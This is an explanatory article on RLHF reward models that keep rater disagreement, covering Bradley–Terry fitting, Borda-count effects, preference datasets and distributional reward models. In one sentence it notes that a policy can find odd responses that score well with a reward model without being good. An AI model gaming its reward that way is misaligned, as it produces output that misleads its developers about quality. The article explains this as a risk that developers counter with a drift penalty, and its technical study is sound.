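# Reward models that preserve rater disagreement: distributional, mixture and personalized approaches

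## Preference data, reward models and why raters disagree

A reward model scores a language model's responses to a prompt, and developers use those scores to train the language model. To build a reward model, they ask people, called raters, annotators or labelers, to read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the chosen responses. Raters often disagree, but the usual reward model gives each response a single number, which cannot show whether some raters liked the response and others disliked it. Researchers have proposed several kinds of reward model that preserve this disagreement.

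### From comparisons to a policy

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model that has learned to predict text on examples of good responses. Next, raters compare pairs of responses from this model, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are useful because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example, and most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

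The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, a rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73 percent, and at two points it is 88 percent.

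To fit the model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater chose response w over response l, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher than the rejected one, and grows when it scores lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it, and comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. If 70 percent of the raters who see a pair prefer A (a vote share of 0.7), the loss on that pair alone is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This calculation uses the vote share but no information about who the raters are.

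Training the policy on reward alone would be risky, because a reward model is imperfect and a policy can find odd responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each prompt, the policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response from the policy, E is the average over such responses, and π_ref is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a response and the probability the starting model gives it. It is zero when the two models agree. The constant τ sets the price of drift.

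This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.85, as in the example above, the best policy at τ = 1 produces them in the ratio 70 to 30. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the response that 30 percent of raters preferred.

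Developers approximate the solution by sampling responses, scoring them and updating the policy in small steps, often using the proximal policy optimization algorithm. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same single scale of reward.

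### Where disagreement drops out of the data

Much of the disagreement among raters is lost before anyone fits a model. In many datasets only one person judges each pair, so contested pairs can't be identified from the labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the comparisons that became the public dataset HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose one. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data contain no ties. The researchers did not select workers for agreement. When they later labeled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63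 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Other projects collect several labels per pair and then merge them, usually by majority vote. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. After the vote, a pair that split four raters three to one looks the same as a pair on which all four agreed.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA that was filtered to reduce disagreement. At least three raters scored each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on five-point scales. If the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the response, and the project kept the three scores closest to one another. The labeling contractor removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped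 every pair in which the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The filtering removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.465 to 0.791.

This was reasonable because contradictory labels can make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score, and part of the gain came from clearer instructions. But a rule that removes people for disagreeing removes both careless raters and raters with minority tastes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from individual preference and give this as one reason for not setting the final threshold lower. Practice has since changed somewhat, and NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 includes the individual preferences of up to three raters for each pair.

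Preference data often omit the rater's identity as well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not an input to the reward model. When developers pool labels anonymously, the rater's identity becomes hidden context, as does the instruction the rater was following. HH-RLHF contains one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and a reward model fitted to both at once has no information about which standard applied to each pair. If u(A, z) is the utility of response A under hidden context z, the data reflect only how often u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z), averaged over z.

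### Inconsistency, difference and uncertainty

Suppose that 70 percent of the labels on some type of pair favor the shorter response. Very different situations could lie behind that figure.

Raters may disagree because each of them is inconsistent. If every rater slightly prefers short responses, for example, each might choose the shorter one about seven times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model already allows for this inconsistency. A common refinement gives each rater a reliability parameter β and models the probability of choosing A over B as σ(β(r(x, A) − r(x, B))). With a reward gap of one point, a rater with β = 3 picks the higher-reward response 95 percent of the time, and a rater with β = 0.2 only 55 percent. A positive β changes how consistently a rater favors the higher-reward response, but it cannot represent a rater with the opposite preference.

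It could also be that 70 percent of raters always want the shorter response and 30 percent always want the longer one, so the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) explicitly distinguish such differences from irrationality. They are less concerned with irrational raters than with raters whose preferences differ but may each be rational, and they object to the standard assumption that all choices come from one utility function.

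The figure could also be based on very little data. Seven labels out of ten are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 90 percent, while 700 out of 1,000 narrow the range to roughly 67 to 73 percent. This is the reward model's uncertainty. More labels of the same kind reduce it but don't affect the other two. For example, a population that splits 70 to 30 will still split that way after a million comparisons.

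Asking the same people again would show whether individual raters are wavering or the population is divided. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair can't distinguish the two, since both produce the same 70 percent. The distinction affects what a developer should do next, because averaging recovers what a wavering rater wants but can produce a response that suits neither group in a divided population.

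The models in the following sections are mainly meant to capture stable differences between raters, though not all of them isolate those differences cleanly. Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context to include momentary noise in a person's judgment, so a model of its effects also captures a rater's inconsistency. Some personalized models, including the one Poddar and colleagues propose, also estimate their uncertainty about a person from the few choices that person has made.

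### What raters disagree about

Raters may disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them are careless. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreement in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, after obtaining and releasing the individual labels. Their HelpSteer2 data includes the contested pairs that the main release leaves out, and four raters compared each pair in MultiPref. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which every label was a tie or a slight preference. About 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

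The researchers then read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes. To test the list, three of the researchers independently labeled 50 further pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below cannot be added to get a total for each class.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
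| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output, mistakes | 14% | 24% |

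Style is the most common class of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and length is the most common single cause. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. An underspecified prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to act as a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server's strengths in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Refusals cause much more disagreement in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2, probably because some MultiPref prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while most HelpSteer2 prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

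Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preference causes most disagreements, and that factors such as verbosity, complexity and the reading of a vague prompt influence more than 75 percent of them. They also find that ordinary reward models favor one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. Both findings count against treating disagreement as noise. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because the samples are small enough that a figure of 20 percent could easily be off by ten points, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

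The list also classifies pairs rather than raters. A rater who prefers short answers will probably still prefer them tomorrow, but a rater who guessed at the meaning of a vague prompt might guess differently next time. When one rater spots a factual error that another misses, the two may want the same thing. The 75 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on stable differences in taste within these samples than as a measurement of them.

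### The datasets

Five datasets recur in experiments on disagreement. Two, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, were originally ordinary training data. MultiPref has more labels per pair, from a smaller pool of 189 raters.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to hold conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses and rated each on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100. Other researchers can convert these scores into preference pairs. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good.

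Poddar and colleagues introduced UltraFeedback-P, which simulates all its raters on top of UltraFeedback, an existing dataset whose judgments come from GPT-4. Because the designers choose what the simulated raters disagree about and how often, researchers can easily check whether a model has recovered the right groups. It is hard to tell from this data whether real people divide so neatly.

| Dataset | Raters per pair | Pairs per rater | Rater identifiers |
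|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 1 | Very uneven; at one stage about 20 people supplied 80% of the data | Not kept |
| UltraFeedback-P | Simulated | Set by the designers | Known by construction |
| MultiPref | 4 | About 225 | Separate labels released; no identifiers described |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | About 40 | Separate labels released; no identifiers described |
| PRISM | 1, the author of the prompt | About 20 | Pseudonymous ID and personal profile |

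In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) count an average of 19.5 preference examples per person in PRISM. Zhang and colleagues report 75 examples per rater for HelpSteer2, but they probably counted single responses rather than pairs. With about 1,000 raters and an average of 3.41 labels for each of 12,000 pairs, each rater would have labeled roughly 40 pairs.

None of the human datasets supports every kind of analysis. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 allow a direct estimate of the vote share on a pair, but it is rough because it comes from only three to five people. PRISM lets researchers follow one person across many prompts, but it provides no vote shares because no two participants judged the same conversation. Labels cost money, so on a fixed budget, a project that pays for more raters per pair can label fewer pairs.

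The alternatives to the single score fall into three families. Distributional reward models output a probability distribution over rewards for each response instead of one number. Mixture models describe the population as several rater types, each with its own reward function and weight. Personalized reward models use information about one rater, such as a few past choices, to predict that rater's rewards.

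## What a single reward score does with disagreement

Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer response A to response B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the vote share, or on every rater's choice as a separate comparison, fits this pair best with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. That gap is the same whether every rater finds the responses nearly equal or two groups have strong and opposite preferences. Training on the majority vote instead discards the 60 percent figure too. The loss on the pair then keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap depends on the other training pairs and on when training stops.

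*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares training on vote shares with training on majority votes, using four datasets with several judgments per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Models trained on vote shares had smaller reward gaps. Training on majority votes sometimes improved accuracy but tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and MultiPref data, switching from vote shares to majority votes raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 71.7 to 75.9 percent. On the benchmark PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3 to 57.1 percent, and the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.236 to 0.295.

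A real reward model scores many responses, so its predictions for different pairs must also be consistent with each other. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the two reward gaps add up to 0.81, and the model has to predict that A beats C 69 percent of the time. A divided population may not follow this pattern. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot always reproduce the votes of a mixed population, even if each type of rater follows its own Bradley–Terry model. When it cannot, the fitted rewards are a compromise that only approximates the votes.

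### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the compromise is. Take n possible responses to a prompt, and write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons that a wins against b, averaged over all hidden context. Set p(a, a) to one half. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of being preferred:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b).

According to their theorem, the fitted reward model scores a higher than b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

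The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. For response a, this condition works out to

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b).

The right side is n times the Borda count of a. The left side is the function Σ_b σ(t − r(b)) evaluated at t = r(a). This function is the same for every response and rises with t, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The result also holds with the usual penalty on large rewards.

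The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted. Each voter ranks the options, and an option earns a point for every option ranked below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between this rule and the Bradley–Terry formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the link still holds when the comparisons come from people with different utility functions.

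The theorem fixes the order of the rewards but not their size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that a policy trained on these rewards without a penalty for drifting from the starting model would always produce the response with the highest Borda count. With the penalty, training multiplies that response's probability by the largest factor, but its final frequency also depends on the starting model. Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for direct preference optimization, so skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

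Real reward models may not be flexible enough for the theorem to apply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a construction by Ge and colleagues in which rewards must be a linear function of a response's features. The best-fitting model then ranks one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. Borda count would never do this, because if every rater prefers one response to another, each rater also ranks it above more of the alternatives. The error comes from requiring the reward function to be linear. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss that prevents such errors and also makes the ranking consistent with pairwise majority votes.

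### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect of Borda count with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of the customers come from high-income families, most comparisons will favor responses that leave the grant out, and the chatbot will learn to mention it less. This saves most students a minor inconvenience, but some low-income students may not learn how they could afford college. Mentioning the grant has a lower Borda count than leaving it out, even though its average utility is higher.

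Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case. Every rater gives response 1 a reward of 0.5. Nine raters in ten slightly prefer response 2 and give it 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and gives it −10. Response 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. But response 2 wins about 56 percent of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher score.

The strength of a rater's preference counts for little because each comparison records only a choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each rater ranks all the responses by their own utilities, a response's Borda count equals its average percentile across raters. If a low-income student already ranks the grant information first, doubling its value to that student doesn't change its Borda count.

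Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Limiting the influence of strong feelings harms the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility has problems too, since it requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal average utility. Still, a developer who treats the learned reward as an average of what people want will sometimes be wrong, and the reward model's output will not show the error.

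### When the ranking matches average utility

In the best case for a single score, Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by average utility if raters' deviations from each response's average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also needs a mild technical assumption, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Under these conditions, the response with the higher average utility in any pair is more likely than not to beat the other, and at least as likely as the other to beat any third response, so its Borda count is higher.

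Momentary noise could plausibly meet this condition. If raters misjudge every response by a random amount of about the same size, the errors average out. Stable differences in taste are less likely to meet it. Utilities for the grant information vary far more than utilities for general advice on essays, so the distributions differ. Independence also fails if a rater who likes one short response more than average also likes other short responses more than average. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it doesn't guarantee a wrong order.

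A single reward score can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with an example of three responses and three groups of raters.

| Response | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
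| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response A has by far the highest average utility, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to B and 60 percent prefer it to C. But 90 percent prefer B to C, a weak response, and this lifts B's Borda count above A's. The learned reward is therefore highest for B, even though most raters prefer A to B.

### The summary that no group strongly favors

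Borda count can also favor a middle option. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as favoring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally common types of rater judge summaries by length.

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
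| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward of the three. To find its Borda count, suppose each type of rater chooses according to its own Bradley–Terry model. The medium summary then beats the short one 73 percent of the time with two of the types and 5 percent of the time with the raters who want short summaries, for an overall vote share of 50.3 percent. It gets the same share against the long summary, while short and long tie. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, and the learned policy prefers it.

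In this example, the medium summary's vote share of 50.3 percent corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.013, so a policy with τ = 1 that starts from equal probabilities would produce it only about 1 percent more often than either of the others. If raters were consistent, with each type always choosing its higher-reward summary, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons against both the short and the long one. The gap would grow to 0.69, and the policy would produce the medium summary half the time at τ = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at τ = 0.1.

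Someone concerned about the worst-off raters would choose the medium summary, because it gives every type a reward of 1, while the short summary gives one type 4 and the other two nothing. A rater type's choices reveal its rewards only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues favor the average because a weighted sum of the types' rewards is the only kind of combination that ranks responses the same way whatever those constants are. They also acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is ultimately a social and political question.

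In one simulation, three types of raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text relabeled the prompts and responses in HH-RLHF. A standard reward model based on Llama-3-8B, trained on one anonymous label per pair, correctly ordered 89.6 percent of about 17,000 test pairs by average reward. A second model, trained on labels that all three types had agreed on, reached 93.9 percent. Ignoring the rater types therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, but the model still ordered most pairs correctly even though the raters' tastes were strongly opposed.

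### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

The Borda count of a response depends on what it competes against. If a dataset contains some responses more often than others, the average in the formula gives those responses more weight. Shirali and colleagues write this version as

BC_D(y) = E[P(y preferred to y′)],

where the alternative y′ comes from the distribution D of responses in the dataset. The average reward of a response doesn't depend on D at all.

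The Borda count ranking can be sensitive to how often each response appears among the alternatives. In an example with two equally common rater types and three responses, one type gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, and it also has the highest Borda count if the third response makes up 2 percent of the alternatives. If that share rises to 4 percent, the first response has the highest Borda count instead. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number of comparisons.

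To find out how often real opinions have this property, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then searched for a distribution of alternatives that gives a different Borda ranking than equal sampling does.

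Such a distribution existed for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top answer changed in 136 of them. In half of the cases, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability between answers was enough.

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving 20 percent of the sampling probability changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

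These figures show what could happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in training. The researchers looked for the smallest shift that would change each question's ranking, and for 80 percent of the questions they found that no shift would change it. They also report that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions, perhaps because the political groups often gave similar answers. The pairwise votes are also estimates, because survey respondents chose from a list instead of comparing pairs. Still, the dependence on sampling is relevant to language models, because raters usually compare responses from whichever models the developers are using. Changing those models could reorder the rewards even if no rater's preferences changed.

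### Contested pairs in trained reward models

The theory describes an ideal fit to unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues tested how trained reward models score contested pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority vote for each pair or every rater's label as a separate example. They then recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own preferred response on at least 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A value of 0.5 means the two rewards are equal.

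| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejects the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call the pair a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

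On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, and they were most confident where raters strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on all labels lowered confidence on contested and uncontested pairs alike but did not separate the two. On HelpSteer2, by contrast, confidence was slightly lower on contested pairs. The subsets where raters strongly preferred opposite responses are small, with only 74 pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2.

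The models did assign smaller reward gaps to ties, which suggests that they can detect when two responses are similar in quality but not when a pair divides raters. This may be because the responses in contested pairs often differ in length or format. If most raters like detail, for instance, a model can learn to reward it everywhere, including on pairs where many raters prefer the shorter response.

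Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small reward gap could identify contested pairs. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing would give 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.49, and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.40.

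Later experiments by Fang and colleagues (2026) confirm only part of this result. They show that training on vote shares shrinks reward gaps, but this finding comes from comparing two kinds of training label, so it does not establish whether the gaps shrink most on contested pairs.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many out of ten raters would prefer each response in 150 pairs. They then compared the averaged estimates with the predictions of a popular reward model based on DeBERTa-V3. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer but only 0.57 for prompts with several. The comparison used estimates rather than real votes, and only 44 of the prompts had a single correct answer.

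Padmakumar and colleagues then tried to improve the single score without collecting more human labels. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times and changed the loss to require a larger score gap on pairs where the ten judgments agreed. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and stayed at 0.80 on the others.

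## Reward models that output a probability distribution

A distributional reward model gives each response a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their version distributional preference learning. The utility u(a, z) of response a depends on the hidden context z, which varies across the population, and the model estimates the resulting distribution of utilities. When z is the rater's identity, this distribution shows the share of raters who would give the response each reward.

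The distribution's width reflects hidden context rather than a shortage of labels, so more data doesn't shrink the distribution to a point. To build an ensemble, by contrast, developers train several ordinary reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start, and treat the gaps between their scores as a sign of uncertainty. With enough data the scores should converge, even for a response that divides raters, unless the developers fit the ensemble to vote shares.

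Confidence bounds on a reward also measure the model's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Lu and Sun let raters' reliability vary with context and derive bounds on the estimated reward. Wide bounds are a reason to collect more labels, but when rewards vary widely across raters, developers have reason to consider whose preferences the policy should follow.

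### The mean-and-variance model

The simpler form of distributional preference learning models the rewards for each response with a normal distribution. The language model's final layer has two outputs. The first is the mean reward μ(a), and a smooth function converts the second into a positive standard deviation σ(a).

To train this model on comparisons, Siththaranjan and colleagues need the probability that a beats b. They treat the two rewards as independent draws from their distributions. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². Response a wins when the difference is positive, so

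P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss for a comparison that a won is minus the logarithm of this probability, known as a probit loss. The idea of comparing two normally distributed utilities goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

The probit curve has almost the same shape as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. The important difference is the denominator, which lets the variance of the reward differ between responses. Suppose two responses have a mean reward of 1, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other, which divides raters, has a standard deviation of 3. Each is compared with other responses whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5.

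| Opponent's mean reward | Vote share of the uncontroversial response | Vote share of the divisive response |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 0 | 92% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 26% |

A divisive response loses more often to weak opponents and wins more often against strong ones than a response with the same mean reward that raters agree on, so comparisons can reveal the spread of rewards even if raters never report one. In most preference datasets, however, raters see each response in only one pair. The model then has to fit two means and two standard deviations to a single vote share, so it can learn which responses are divisive only by generalizing from similar ones.

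### The categorical model

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't show one group of raters near the top of the scale and another near the bottom. The categorical form can. It fixes n evenly spaced reward values u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ and outputs a probability p(uᵢ | a) for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten values between 0 and 1. The probability that a beats b is a double sum over every combination of rewards:

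P(a preferred to b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · h(i, j),

where h(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is larger than uⱼ, 0 if it is smaller and one half if they are equal. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice.

For example, suppose rewards can only be 0, ½ or 1. Response a has a reward of 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Response b has a reward of ½ with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. Response a wins outright with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the two tie at 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Adding half of the tie probability brings response a's vote share to 63 percent.

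The double sum depends on the order of the reward values but not on the distances between them. The even spacing is therefore a convention that comparisons cannot confirm or correct, but it affects any mean or variance calculated from the categorical model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried both forms on an artificial problem with a known answer. The responses are numbers between 0 and 1, and a coin flip is the hidden context. Below 0.8, the utility of a response equals its number. From 0.8 upward, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on the coin. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the whole range, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at the threshold. An ordinary reward model followed the Borda count. The distributional models gave much wider distributions to responses above 0.8, where utility depends on the coin.

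### Measuring hidden context with r²

The distributions also give an estimate of how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. In regression, r² is the share of variation that the inputs explain. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a counterpart for reward distributions:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]).

Here Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean reward across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance of the reward within a response. If hidden context had no effect, every σ(a) would be zero and r² would be 1. If the means had a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response were 1, r² would be 0.75, and hidden context would account for the remaining quarter of the variance under the model.

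The researchers tested the measure on HH-RLHF, treating the labeling standard, helpfulness or harmlessness, as the hidden context. Most prompts in the harmlessness half of the original data try to provoke harmful behavior, so a model could infer the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each kind of label separately and on both together.

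| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two standards without labels for which one applied lowered r² in both forms of the model. On the combined data, the mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model at picking the more helpful response (68.4 percent versus 68.2 percent).

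The individual values are harder to interpret. The two forms give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness labels, so r² is only comparable across datasets when the same kind of model is used. Part of the gap may come from an adjustment to the categorical loss that slightly rewards spread-out distributions to stabilize training. The experiment also provides little evidence about disagreement between people, because the researchers created the conflict by combining two sets of instructions, and a language model supplied many of the labels. They leave open when distributional preference learning recovers the true distribution of utilities.

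### The scale problem

In the mean-and-variance model, comparisons cannot determine how large the rewards or their spreads are. Fang and colleagues prove that two kinds of change leave every preference probability the same. Adding a constant to all the means has no effect, just as in the Bradley–Terry model. The second is new: a developer can multiply all the means and all the standard deviations by any positive constant c, because

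(cμ(a) − cμ(b)) / √(c²σ(a)² + c²σ(b)²) = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²).

If 60 percent of raters prefer response A to response B, the gap between the means could be 0.25 with a combined spread (the square root in the denominator) of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The first looks like mild disagreement over two similar responses and the second like sharp disagreement, but no number of comparisons could distinguish them. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

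The constant cancels out of r² and out of the ratio of two responses' spreads under the same model. But a standard deviation of 2 means nothing by itself, so a rule that flags every response above a fixed spread could give different results after retraining, even if the new model predicts exactly the same votes.

Fang and colleagues also found that the means and standard deviations of a model trained on HelpSteer2 were strongly correlated, so the standard deviation seemed to add little to the mean. A more likely cause than the scale problem is that a single vote share per pair gives little information about the spread of either response's reward. The scale problem cannot explain the correlation, since multiplying all the means and standard deviations by one constant doesn't change it.

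### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Fang and colleagues' solution is to add information about single responses. Choose two reward thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, which can be thought of as "acceptable" and "good". Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of raters whose reward for a response reaches each one. Under the normal distribution,

q₁ = Φ((μ − τ₁)/σ) and q₂ = Φ((μ − τ₂)/σ).

Write z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. The two equations become μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives

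σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂), and then μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

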